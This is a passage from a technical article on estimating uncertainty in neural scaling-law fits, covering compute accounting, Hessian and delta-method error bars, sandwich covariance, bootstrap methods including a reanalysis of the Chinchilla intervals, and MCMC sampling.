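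The usual approximation C ≈ 6ND leaves out the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Porian and colleagues account for it by adding n·d·l to N, where n is the length of text processed at once, d is the model's width and l is its number of layers. This term adds 10% to 21% for their 16 models, with no steady trend, and including it made little difference to their results. Li and colleagues also saw no visible effect from using 6ND. Except for very long texts, the omission should matter little, because even if the omitted share fell from 20% to zero over five decades of compute, the exponent would change by less than 2%.

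Leaving out the model's head, the final layer that produces the token probabilities, causes a much larger drift. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* omitted it. In the grid of Porian and colleagues, the omission lowers the smallest model's parameter count by 93.5%, from 5.17 million to 0.33 million, and the largest model's by 8.4%, from 902 million to 826 million. This widens the range of sizes from 174-fold to 2,500-fold. Most of the widening is at the small end, so the omission bends the curve as well as changing its slope.

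### Tuning that varies with scale

Porian and colleagues investigated why *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and the Chinchilla paper reached such different conclusions about the best model size. They reproduced the older paper's setup and then corrected it step by step. The table gives the RefinedWeb results for the exponent a, where the best model size is proportional to C^a and C is compute.

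| Setup | a | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the older setup | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Head included in the compute count | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 |

Warmup is the initial period when the learning rate rises to its full value. The older setup fixed it at about 1.57 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. It also used batches so large that small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

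The intervals in the table are all narrow, but those in the top and bottom rows are far apart. They come from random perturbations of the measured losses, so they account for noise but not for errors in the compute count or the warmup. Goodness of fit did not reveal the problem either, since R² was 0.999 for the original setup and 0.997 for the tuned one. Extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference between exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 changes the recommended model size by a factor of ten.

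The same mistakes distort the losses. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at low compute but made little difference at larger scales. These errors are many times larger than seed noise and always have the same sign.

Poorly trained small models make the loss appear to fall faster with scale. This makes the forecast too optimistic if E is fixed, but can make it too optimistic or too pessimistic if the fit estimates E. In the three-run ladder, raising the smallest model's loss by 0.02 and the middle model's by 0.01 lowers the forecast by 0.02. Raising only the smallest model's loss by 0.02 increases the forecast by about 0.02, because the fitted curve bends more sharply and has a higher floor.

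Two errors can also cancel. Porian and colleagues found nearly the same curve of lowest loss against compute in the original and fully corrected setups, because the inflated losses offset the undercounted compute. They suggest this may be a coincidence. A constant plus a power law extrapolated well for the tuned runs but poorly for their other experiments. They also trained a 901-million-parameter model with more compute than any run in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 was in line with the tuned trend.

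### Which runs enter the fit

A bad learning rate or an unstable training run raises the loss above what a well-trained model of the same size would reach. These errors only go upward, so they don't average out. Least squares fits the mean of the runs and least absolute deviations fits the median, so both fits are too high if many runs are poor. Checkpoints taken before the learning rate has decayed can have the same bias.

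Keeping only the best run at each budget creates a bias in the other direction when the runs differ only by chance. With a seed standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest loss among ten equally good runs is on average 0.015 below their mean, and the lowest among five is 0.012 below. If a team keeps the best of ten runs at the smallest scale of the three-run ladder and the best of five at the middle scale, but does only one run at the largest, the forecast at s = 5 rises by about 0.03. If the runs differ in learning rate, part of the improvement is real, and keeping the best one is reasonable as long as the team will tune the target model equally well.

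Li and colleagues tested several rules for selecting runs on their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Fixing one learning rate for all sizes gave a very different law than tuning it for each size and dataset. Surprisingly, including the runs at every learning rate gave a law close to the tuned one. The range of tokens per parameter also mattered. Above 10²² FLOPs, fits to runs with ratios of at most 18 put the best ratio below 18, and fits to runs with ratios of at least 22 put it above 22.

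Removing outliers is also a form of selection, and an error bar calculated afterward doesn't include the uncertainty about which runs to remove. One of the filters that Czech and colleagues used flagged 28 points, all among the smallest or largest models on their IsoFLOP curves. Some of these may have been bad runs, but a smooth curve through the other points is also least reliable at its ends. On the Chinchilla data, the full set of filters reduced the estimated compute wasted by following Approach 2 from 37.9% of the budget to 12.5%.

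### What papers leave unreported

Readers often can't check these assumptions. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 23 do not describe their curve fitting, 15 do not say how they counted parameters or training compute, and 22 do not say how they evaluated the models, including which checkpoints they used. Only 19 provide analysis code.

The missing details affect the error bar as well as the best fit. A reader needs the number of separate runs to work out an effective sample size, and the rule for counting compute to tell whether an error in compute is constant or drifts. Only 17 of the papers released their scores or model checkpoints. To examine the residuals for the other 34, an outsider has to read the points off the published figures.

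## Error bars from the Hessian

The curve passes through every point in the three-run ladder, so three equations are enough to turn measurement errors into forecast errors. Real ladders usually have more runs than parameters, so the fit leaves residuals, and the standard error bar comes from the curvature of the fitting loss at its minimum.

### From curvature to covariance

Let θ̂ be the best-fitting parameters and d a small step away from them. The fitting loss F has zero slope at its minimum, so to second order

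F(θ̂ + d) ≈ F(θ̂) + ½·dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian. This approximation makes the fit region an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where the fitting loss curves weakly.

In least squares, F is half the sum of squared residuals. Its Hessian is JᵀJ plus a term that multiplies each residual by the second derivatives of the curve. Fitting software usually drops that second term, which is small when the residuals are small. If e is the vector of errors in the measured losses, the errors move the best fit by approximately

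d = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe

For independent errors with standard deviation σ, the covariance matrix of the parameters is therefore

Σ = σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹

Its diagonal contains the variance of each parameter, and the other entries contain the covariances between pairs. With n runs and p parameters, the usual estimate of σ² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. For the three-run ladder this is zero divided by zero, so σ has to come from elsewhere, such as repeated runs with different seeds. Taking σ = 0.01 as before gives:

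| Parameter | Best fit | Standard deviation | Correlation with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.000 | 0.100 | 1 |
| A | 1.000 | 0.098 | −0.995 |
| q | 0.600 | 0.049 | −0.988 |

The inverse Hessian gives a covariance only if the fitting loss is a log-likelihood, as Brastein, Lie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating uncertainty of model parameters obtained using numerical optimisation*. For other losses, the error bar depends on how the loss is scaled. Averaging a penalty over 50 runs instead of summing it leaves the best fit unchanged but divides H by 50, so an error bar taken directly from H⁻¹ becomes about seven times as wide.

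### The delta method

Let g be the gradient of the forecast, which is the change in predicted loss per unit change in each parameter. At s = 5 its entries are 1 for E, 0.078 for A and 0.648 for q. A small parameter error d changes the forecast by gᵀd, so

forecast variance = gᵀΣg

This formula is the delta method. In the example it gives a variance of 0.00373 and a standard deviation of 0.061. The 95% interval is 2.078 ± 1.96 × 0.061, or 1.958 to 2.197. The sensitivities to the three losses give the same answer directly:

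0.01 × √(1.18² + 4.32² + 4.14²) = 0.061

An error of 0.01 in each run has grown sixfold. The size of the prediction error depends on the distance from the runs. Its standard deviation is 0.008 at s = 1.5, between the second and third runs, and 0.027 at s = 3. Far beyond the ladder, it approaches 0.100, the standard deviation of E.

Much of the amplification comes from estimating the floor, E. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates the corresponding sensitivities for a power law without E, fitted as a straight line on logarithmic axes. For runs at s = 0, 1 and 2 and a target at s = 5, the sensitivities are −1.67, 0.33 and 2.33, so independent errors of equal size in log loss grow about threefold. Fixing E at 2 in the three-run example would cut the forecast's standard deviation from 0.061 to 0.005, but this is a real gain only if E is known that precisely.

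The covariances matter as much as the variances. Leaving them out of the three-run calculation gives 0.105 instead of 0.061, because the calculation then ignores how a lower floor offsets a slower decay. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) omits the covariance term from the error bar on an exponent derived from two measured properties of text. That is correct if the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated, but the errors in parameters from a single fit are usually correlated.

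The interval from 1.958 to 2.197 is for the average loss at one target scale. Including a scatter of 0.01 to predict a single new run would hardly widen it. A band meant to contain the whole curve at once needs a larger multiplier. Brastein and colleagues distinguish intervals for one quantity from joint regions for several parameters. For three parameters, the 95% multiplier is 2.80 instead of 1.96, so the wider band at s = 5 runs from 1.907 to 2.248.

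### Fitting log A instead of A

Chinchilla-style fits use the logarithms of A, B and E, which changes the parameter intervals. If σ is 0.05 in the three-run example, the standard deviation of A is 0.49, and a symmetric interval for A runs from 0.04 to 1.96. A symmetric interval for log A becomes asymmetric when converted back to A, running from 0.38 to 2.62.

The forecast's first-order variance is the same whether the fit uses A or log A. Switching to log A divides the parameter's standard deviation by A and multiplies the forecast's sensitivity to it by A, so the factors cancel. In general, if M is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, the forecast's gradient g becomes Mᵀg, the parameter covariance Σ becomes M⁻¹Σ(M⁻¹)ᵀ, and the variance gᵀΣg is unchanged. With the full Hessian, this holds only at an exact minimum. Elsewhere, the change of variables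 adds a term to the Hessian proportional to the remaining slope of the fitting objective.

Transforming the forecast itself does change the interval. In the original example, an interval symmetric in log loss runs from 1.961 to 2.201. The shift is small here but would be larger for a less certain forecast.

### Delta-method intervals for vision models

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used the delta method to compare two ways of training models on images and text. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the captions. The team trained models in 15 configurations on up to 3 billion image–text samples. It took the lowest error rate at each level of compute and fitted

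error rate = A·(C + B)^(−α) + E

where B flattens the curve at very low compute. The error rate is for zero-shot classification on ImageNet-1k, which means sorting photographs into 1,000 categories without training on that task. The 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus t·√(gᵀΣg), where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. It replaces 1.96 to allow for estimating σ from the residuals. The paper lists 25 CLIP models on the lowest-error frontier, and for 25 runs and four parameters t is 2.08.

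At 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the forecast accuracy was 79.6% for CLIP (78.8–80.4%) and 81.6% for MaMMUT (81.1–82.1%). The intervals don't overlap, which supports the paper's conclusion that MaMMUT does better at large scale. The CLIP forecast is for a model trained on 12.8 billion samples. An existing model of that kind had scored 79.2%, which is inside the interval.

The team then trained a MaMMUT model on 12.8 billion samples. It scored 80.3%, below the forecast of 82.0% (81.5–82.6%). Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data. The dataset had only 1.4 billion distinct samples, so each appeared about nine times, compared with fewer than three times in the fitted runs. That is plausible, but the CLIP model had the same amount of repetition and fell only 0.4 points below its forecast. The interval does not allow for a change in training conditions.

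Held-out runs from the team's own experiments are a better test because they had little repetition. The next table shows forecasts from runs below 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for models that used up to six times as much compute. The last column shows the forecasts without E in the formula.

| Model (samples) | Measured accuracy | Forecast with E | Forecast without E |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16 (3.07 billion) | 76.1% | 74.7% (73.8–75.5) | 76.9% (76.4–77.3) |
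| CLIP L/14 (3.07 billion) | 76.6% | 75.3% (74.4–76.2) | 77.8% (77.4–78.3) |
| CLIP H/14 (3.07 billion) | 78.4% | 77.3% (76.1–78.4) | 80.6% (80.2–81.1) |
| MaMMUT L/14 (1.28 billion) | 74.9% | 74.3% (73.7–74.8) | 75.7% (75.4–76.0) |
| MaMMUT L/14 (3.07 billion) | 78.4% | 77.3% (76.5–78.1) | 79.5% (79.2–79.8) |
| MaMMUT H/14 (3.07 billion) | 79.4% | 79.7% (78.7–80.7) | 82.5% (82.2–82.8) |

With E, four of the six results fall outside their 95% intervals, all by less than a percentage point. After the team raised the compute limit to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, one of the four remaining results fell outside its interval. Six results from two model families are too few to estimate coverage, and some excess misses are expected because the intervals leave out the scatter of a single run.

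Without E, the intervals are about 30% to 55% as wide, and every result falls outside them, as do all four results at the higher compute limit. Removing E, which was loosely constrained, reduced the calculated uncertainty but made the forecasts worse overall.

### Curved fit regions

The delta method replaces the forecast with a straight-line approximation around the best fit. The three-run ladder is simple enough that we can compare this approximation with the exact answer. The table uses the most damaging pattern of errors, in which the middle run's error has the opposite sign to the errors of the other two.

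| Size of each error | Straight-line approximation | Exact forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.981 to 2.174 | 1.967 to 2.163 |
| 0.03 | 1.788 to 2.367 | 1.626 to 2.281 |
| 0.04 | 1.692 to 2.464 | 1.360 to 2.323 |

At 0.01 the approximation is good. At 0.03 the exact forecast can fall by 0.45 but rise by only 0.20, while the approximation allows 0.29 each way and so understates how good the large model might be. At 0.04 the losses can become 2.96, 2.64 and 2.32, which fall by a constant 0.32 per decade. These losses are compatible with an arbitrarily low floor, but the Hessian interval for E with σ = 0.04 still runs from 1.21 to 2.79.

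Brastein and colleagues describe a general limitation of intervals from the Hessian. Such an interval is always symmetric, and it is finite whenever the calculated variance is, so it can't reveal practical non-identifiability. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the fit region of a synthetic ladder and found a long, curved shape that no ellipsoid would match. They used a tolerance of about 90 times the minimum fitting loss to make the shape visible, so an ellipsoid may match the region better at stricter tolerances.

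The approximation also fails when the best fit lies at a boundary. If the ladder's best-fitting E is negative, a search over log E pushes E toward zero and stops at some tiny positive value. The fitting loss still has a slope in E there, but the quadratic formula assumes the slope is zero. The full Hessian in log E then gives nearly the same forecast variance as if E were known to be zero. JᵀJ omits the term that comes from the slope, so it gives the variance as if E could take any value, including impossible negative ones. A program that uses the full Hessian and one that uses JᵀJ can therefore report very different error bars for the same fit.

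### What a pseudoinverse hides

Inverting JᵀJ replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal, so the smallest eigenvalue contributes most to the inverse. For the three-run ladder, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0045, and its direction, which the runs constrain least, accounts for over 99% of the forecast variance.

When a matrix is singular or nearly so, software often substitutes a pseudoinverse, which inverts the eigenvalues above a cutoff and replaces the rest with zero. This assigns zero variance to the directions the ladder constrains least. If the cutoff removed the least constrained direction in the three-run example, the forecast's standard deviation would drop from 0.061 to 0.005, and the 95% interval would shrink to 2.068–2.088.

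A cutoff of one-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue is enough to do this. Cutoffs near machine precision would be too small, but the Hessian for the two-variable Chinchilla formula can be far closer to singular. The units of the parameters also affect which directions fall below a cutoff.

Dropping a direction is safe if the forecast doesn't change along it. On a ladder with one ratio of tokens to parameters, for example, trading A against B hardly affects forecasts at that ratio. The dot product of the forecast gradient with each dropped direction tests this. If the result is clearly different from zero, the error bar is too small. A negative eigenvalue is a more obvious warning, because it implies a negative variance and shows that the search did not stop at a minimum.

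### Huber curvature and the L-BFGS matrix

The Huber penalty causes a different problem because its second derivative is 1 for residuals smaller than δ and 0 for larger ones. Runs with large residuals therefore drop out of the main part of the Hessian, even though they still affect the best fit. If residuals average 1%, only about five runs in a ladder of 50 remain to constrain the five parameters of the Chinchilla formula. A tiny change in one run's loss can move it across the threshold and change the error bar abruptly. The rest of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the scaling formula itself and does not measure how informative the runs are.

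The approximate inverse Hessian from L-BFGS can be a poor estimate of the parameters' covariance, because the algorithm builds it only to choose its next step. L-BFGS starts from a multiple of the identity matrix and corrects it using recent steps (the last ten by default in SciPy) and the changes in gradient along them. In directions the search did not explore, the matrix keeps its arbitrary starting value. A search that begins close to the minimum and stops after two steps has explored at most two of the five directions in the Chinchilla formula's parameter space. Two searches that reach the same minimum by different paths can also return different matrices.

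The search may also stop too early. Mlodozeniec and Frei use SciPy's default settings, as is common, which let L-BFGS stop once every slope is below 0.00001. With δ = 0.001, the slope of the average Huber penalty with respect to log E can never exceed 0.001, so the default threshold is 1% of the steepest possible slope. Along a loosely constrained direction, the slope can fall below this threshold well away from the minimum.

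The remedy is to tighten the tolerance and calculate the Hessian separately at the final point. Brastein and colleagues suggest using finite differences. *Simultaneous Color Glass Condensate fit to deep inelastic scattering* (2026), a particle physics study, used automatic differentiation, which computes exact derivatives from the program code. The result agreed with a more computationally intensive Monte Carlo calculation, which supported the Gaussian approximation for that fit. An exact Hessian still has the Huber problem, because the penalty's curvature really is zero for large residuals.

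### The sandwich covariance

The formula σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹ assumes that the errors are independent and equally large. If they aren't, let Ω be their actual covariance matrix. The best fit still moves by (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀe, so the parameter covariance is

Σ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹·JᵀΩJ·(JᵀJ)⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. It reduces to the earlier formula when Ω is σ² times the identity matrix. In the earlier example where noise falls with scale, it gives the correct forecast standard deviation, while using a single pooled noise level overstates it by about 50%.

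In practice Ω is unknown, and the usual estimate puts the squared residuals on its diagonal. If the data include several checkpoints per run, the estimate also includes the products of residuals within each run to account for their correlation.

A sandwich also works for the Huber penalty. Suppose a share f of the residuals lies within δ and the size of a residual is unrelated to the scale of the run. The outer factors then use f·JᵀJ, and the middle factor is about δ²·JᵀJ, because each large residual contributes a slope of ±δ. The covariance becomes approximately

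Σ ≈ (δ/f)²·(JᵀJ)⁻¹

where J now refers to log losses. With δ = 0.001 and f = 0.1, the effective noise is 0.01, or 1% of the loss. But f is hard to estimate from a small ladder. If three of 50 residuals happen to fall within δ instead of five, the error bar is two-thirds wider.

Sandwich estimators based on residuals work poorly on small ladders. The three-run fit has no residuals, so its estimated error bar would be zero. In larger ladders, the smallest and largest runs pull the curve toward themselves and leave small residuals, which makes the estimate too low where accuracy matters most. Grouping checkpoints by run requires many separate runs. With five runs and the five-parameter Chinchilla formula, a least-squares sandwich estimator always gives zero variance along at least one direction in parameter space, however many checkpoints each run has.

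The sandwich estimator corrects only for wrong assumptions about the size and correlation of the errors. It still relies on a quadratic approximation, so it doesn't help when the region of good fits is curved, the best fit lies at a boundary or a poorly constrained direction has been discarded. It also can't detect an error shared by every run, which shifts E but leaves the residuals the same. Poorly tuned small runs can shift the forecast without leaving large residuals. If the true relation isn't a constant plus a power law, the sandwich estimates how much the best curve of that form would vary from one ladder of runs to another, but the interval is still centred on the wrong curve's forecast.

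## Random sampling: bootstrap, Gaussian draws and posteriors

Random sampling generates many complete parameter sets instead of using the straight-line formula. Each set gives a forecast at the target scale, and the spread of those forecasts is the error bar. What the error bar means depends on how the sets were generated.

### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap imitates collecting a new ladder by drawing runs from the existing one:

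1. Draw n runs from the n runs in the ladder, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Refit the scaling law to the drawn runs.
3. Calculate the forecast at the target scale.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the forecasts as a 95% interval.

The spread estimates how much the forecast would vary between ladders of n independent runs from the same population. Like the sandwich covariance, this method allows for noise that changes with scale, but it doesn't need a quadratic approximation. If the data include several checkpoints per run, step 1 should draw whole runs.

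A ladder isn't really a random sample, because the researchers chose its scales. Any given run is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap resamples. If the largest size has only one run, over a third of the refits therefore have to extrapolate from a smaller size. McCourt and colleagues drew 1,500 resamples for each rate of simulated hardware error and call their intervals conservative for this reason. They had four runs at each of their largest sizes, so only about 2% of resamples miss the very largest size. Those resamples hardly affect an interquartile range, but they could account for much of a 2.5% tail.

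The three-run ladder is too small for this method. Of the 27 equally likely resamples, six contain all three runs and reproduce the original fit exactly. The other 21 have too few distinct runs to determine three parameters. A parametric bootstrap instead adds random errors from an assumed error model to the losses and refits each time. With Gaussian errors of 0.01, the 95% interval for the forecast at s = 5 is about 1.94 to 2.18, slightly below the Hessian's 1.96 to 2.20.

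### The Chinchilla intervals

A bootstrap's reliability depends on its refits, and the Chinchilla paper is the best-known example of refits that failed. The paper reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 from Approach 3 for a, the exponent β/(α+β) that relates the best model size to compute. This interval is so narrow that it excludes 0.4565, the value implied by the paper's own unrounded parameters.

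Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. They converted the figure to a format that lists every shape in it, then read each run's model size and compute from its point's position and its loss from the point's colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01. The model-size axis had no tick marks, so they inferred its scale from the labels. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. The main fit excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses.

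The fit then used the published procedure, with the same Huber threshold and grid of starting points. The standard errors come from 4,000 bootstrap resamples of the 240 runs.

| Parameter | Chinchilla paper, unrounded | Refit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

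The refit gives a = 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so an 80% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.54. That is 46 times as wide as the published interval. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 240 × 46², or about 510,000 runs, and the Chinchilla team probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues round the ratio up to 50 and get 600,000 runs.

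After the first version of the reanalysis appeared, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors explained why the interval was so narrow. The team had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of summing them. With several hundred runs, averaging makes the gradient several hundred times smaller, so the optimizer stopped as if it had reached the minimum. Each bootstrap refit therefore ended close to its starting point, whichever runs it used, and the estimates barely varied.

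The main fit also stopped early. On the 240 runs, the log-likelihood is 880 for the refit, 838 for the unrounded Chinchilla parameters and 562 for the published rounded ones. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. A test based on the bootstrap covariance gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁸ for the difference between the unrounded parameters and the refit. The exact figure means little, because 4,000 resamples are too few to check Gaussian tails that far out, but the Chinchilla team's explanation leaves little doubt that the original fit was wrong.

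The error affected the loss forecast less than it affected the parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the unrounded Chinchilla parameters give a loss of 1.921 and the refit gives 1.974. The 0.053 gap is less than half the gap in E, because the faster decline in the refit's data term partly offsets its higher E. The recommended ratio of training tokens to model parameters changed much more. At that scale, the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20. The Chinchilla model used 20, in line with the paper's other two approaches.

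Refitting the same resample from several distant starting points would expose this kind of failure, because a working optimizer should reach the same minimum each time. The table also shows why percentiles are safer than standard errors for skewed parameters. A symmetric 95% interval for B would run from about −450 to 4,620, even though B can't be negative.

### Refits on part of the ladder

Another problem with the ranges in the Chinchilla paper is that they come from fits to 80% subsets drawn without replacement. These subsets overlap heavily, so their fits vary less than fits to new sets of training runs would.

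An average shows by how much. The average of n independent values with variance σ² has variance σ²/n. If a random subset contains a fraction f of the values, its average varies around the full average with variance

(σ²/n)·(1/f − 1)

For f = 0.9 the factor is 0.11, so the standard deviation of the subset averages is only a third of the correct standard error. For f = 0.8 it is half the correct standard error, and for f = 0.5 it equals it. Fitted parameters and forecasts behave approximately like averages when the errors are small, so multiplying each deviation from the full fit by √(f/(1 − f)) corrects their spread. This triples the deviations for 90% subsets and doubles them for 80% subsets.

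Subsampling explains little of why Chinchilla's published interval for the exponent *a* is so narrow. Even with 80% subsets and 400 runs instead of 240, a working optimizer would have given an interval about 0.018 wide, 18 times the published width.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) also uses subsets. Its models pass each token through the same block of layers several times, and each layer uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for any one token. The paper refits its 14-coefficient scaling law 100 times on random 90% subsets and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles as 90% intervals, without describing any rescaling. The last column below triples the deviations.

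| Coefficient | Estimate | Reported interval | Rescaled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ₁, the maximum gain from repeated passes | 0.3682 | 0.3658–0.3723 | 0.3610–0.3805 |
| κ₂, how slowly the gain levels off | 1.4037 | 1.3896–1.4243 | 1.3614–1.4655 |
| θ, how much sparsity increases the gain | 0.3286 | 0.3183–0.3350 | 0.2977–0.3478 |

If the coefficients behave like averages, the reported intervals cover the true value about 42% of the time instead of 90%. The rescaled intervals are still fairly narrow, so the estimates may well be stable. But the law was fitted to more than 1,000 losses, while the main sweep has only 450 combinations of model size, training tokens, experts and passes. Some losses must therefore share settings, and probably runs. If many are checkpoints of the same runs, a random 90% subset rarely leaves out a whole run, and even the rescaled intervals are too narrow. The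 percentiles are also rough, because with 100 refits the reported 5th percentile could easily be the true 1st or 9th.

Chen and colleagues found that, under each of three memory limits, the same design was best in all 100 refits, and concluded that the choice is robust. But the candidates were 300 separate designs, so small changes in the coefficients can leave the best one unchanged. Refitting on subsets of the data also produced only about a third of the appropriate variation. For the largest memory limit, the best design has 1.6 billion active parameters (those that process any one token), while the models in the fitted sweep had at most 1 billion.

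### Resampling the residuals

Another kind of bootstrap keeps every run and changes only its loss. In the version called the wild bootstrap, the steps are:

1. Fit the curve, and record the fitted loss and the residual for each run.
2. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random, and add it to the fitted loss.
3. Refit the curve to these artificial losses and calculate the forecast.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.

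The spread estimates the effect of noise at the scales that the ladder actually contains, assuming that the formula is right and the errors are independent. No refit loses the largest run. Each residual also stays with its own run, so noise can differ between small and large models. (Shuffling residuals between runs would require equal noise everywhere.)

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, used this method with 4,000 refits to get 95% intervals for their fitted parameters. They trained small transformers on text and on random walks, which are sequences of steps between connected points in a network, and fitted loss as a constant plus a power law in either model size or training tokens. The same refits could also give an interval for a forecast.

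They adjusted the percentiles with the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) method. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of refits below the original estimate. If exactly half are below it, z₀ is zero. The acceleration k measures how lopsided the estimate's response is to individual runs, and comes from leaving out each run in turn and refitting. BCa then replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the levels

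Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − k(z₀ + z)))

where z is −1.96 or +1.96, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution. If 60% of the refits fall below the original estimate and k is zero, the interval runs from the 7.3rd to the 99.3rd percentile. The adjustment moves the interval upward because the refits tend to come out too low.

Residuals that are too small affect both the wild bootstrap and the sandwich estimator, and BCa doesn't correct for them. With eight runs and three parameters, they give a standard error about 21% too low. Multiplying the residuals by √(n/(n − p)), for n runs and p parameters, corrects this on average.

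Barkeshli and colleagues also gave intervals for the lowest loss at each level of compute. To get that curve, they fitted a neural network to the measured losses, then fitted a power law to points on the network's smooth surface. The residuals at those points show how closely a power law follows the surface, and the intervals leave out any error in the surface. They also warn that in nearly all cases the fitted parameters were sensitive to the range of data included. The intervals don't reflect this sensitivity, but an analyst can check for it by repeating the whole fit without the smallest runs.

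### Draws from the Hessian's Gaussian

Refitting thousands of times can be slow, so some researchers draw parameter sets directly from the Gaussian distribution that the Hessian implies:

1. Find the best fit and calculate the covariance matrix Σ of the parameters.
2. Draw parameter sets from a Gaussian centred on the best fit with covariance Σ.
3. Calculate the forecast from each set and take percentiles.

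The spread of forecasts from Gaussian draws estimates the same noise-driven uncertainty as the delta method and depends on the same covariance matrix Σ. Gaussian draws use the exact forecast formula, but they still treat the region of well-fitting parameters as an ellipsoid.

*Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (Keane, Onwuli and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models that predict energies and forces in atomic structures. The researchers fitted a three-parameter law to the average error at each of eight training-set sizes, then drew 1,000 parameter sets with the positive parameters on logarithmic scales. With three parameters and eight data points, percentiles from a Gaussian are about 24% narrower than the equivalent Student's t interval.

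The error floor, E, was poorly constrained. Keane and colleagues found that different ways of weighting the data typically changed the exponent by only 1–2%, but could reduce the floor to almost zero. A Gaussian on log E works very badly when E is near zero. If E is 0.001 with a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of log E is 50, and a draw one standard deviation above the best fit multiplies E by about 10²¹. But their covariance calculation uses a pseudoinverse, which could instead give such a poorly constrained direction zero variance.

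Even away from zero, using the exact forecast formula can make the interval worse. In the three-run example with noise of 0.01, Gaussian draws of E, A and q give a 95% interval of about 2.00 to 2.22, while refitting to perturbed losses gave 1.94 to 2.18. The parameter values that fit the runs well lie along a curve, but the Gaussian draws spread along a straight line, so the extreme draws no longer fit the runs. One draw near the lower limit has E = 1.80, A = 1.19 and q = 0.695, and misses the middle run's loss by about 0.03, three times the assumed noise.

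Drawing log E, log A and α instead would raise the upper limit by about another 0.01. Calculating the fitting loss of every draw is a useful check, because the Gaussian is a poor approximation if many draws fit badly. Weighting each draw by the ratio of its likelihood to its Gaussian density can correct the result, provided the draws cover the whole region.

### Uniform draws from the fit region

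A simpler procedure avoids the Hessian and uses the fit region directly:

1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.
2. Draw parameter sets uniformly between those limits.
3. Keep each set whose fitting loss is within the tolerance.
4. Calculate the forecasts from the sets that remain.

The lowest and highest forecasts from the sampled parameter sets estimate the edges of the prediction envelope, but with a finite number of draws they usually fall slightly inside it. Percentiles of these forecasts are harder to interpret because they depend on treating all parameter sets in the region as equally likely. Unlike the envelope, they also change if the program draws α instead of q, or log A instead of A.

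Most draws fall outside the region. If E is drawn from 0 to 2.36, A from 0 to 3 and q from 0 to 1, only about one draw in 12,000 falls inside the joint 95% region for noise of 0.01. The two extra parameters of the Chinchilla formula usually make the search much less efficient. Narrower limits on the parameters raise the acceptance rate, but if the region extends past those limits, they determine the range of forecasts.

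### Markov chain Monte Carlo on a posterior

Bayesian methods weight parameter sets by probability instead of applying a cutoff. They combine the likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that represents what the analyst believes before seeing the ladder. The result is the posterior:

posterior density ∝ prior density × likelihood

For Gaussian errors, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of squared residuals. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws from the posterior by walking through parameter space. In its simplest form:

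1. Start at a parameter set that fits well, and propose a small random step.
2. Divide the posterior density at the proposed point by the density at the current one.
3. If the ratio is at least 1, take the step. Otherwise take it with a probability equal to the ratio. Record the position either way.
4. After many steps, discard the early positions and calculate the forecast from each of the others.

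The spread of these forecasts represents uncertainty about the curve, given the formula, the error model and the prior. To predict a single new run, the analyst adds a random error to each forecast. If σ is unknown, the analyst can sample it in the chain as another parameter, which usually widens the interval for a small ladder.

Loosely constrained directions slow the random walk. With a flat prior, the posterior for the three-run ladder is about 36 times as long in its loosest direction as in its stiffest. A walk with steps small enough for the stiff direction needs roughly 36², or 1,300, moves to cross the region once. Matching the shape of the proposed steps to the covariance from the Hessian helps, unless the region is strongly curved. Comparing chains that start far apart can reveal that they haven't yet covered the region.

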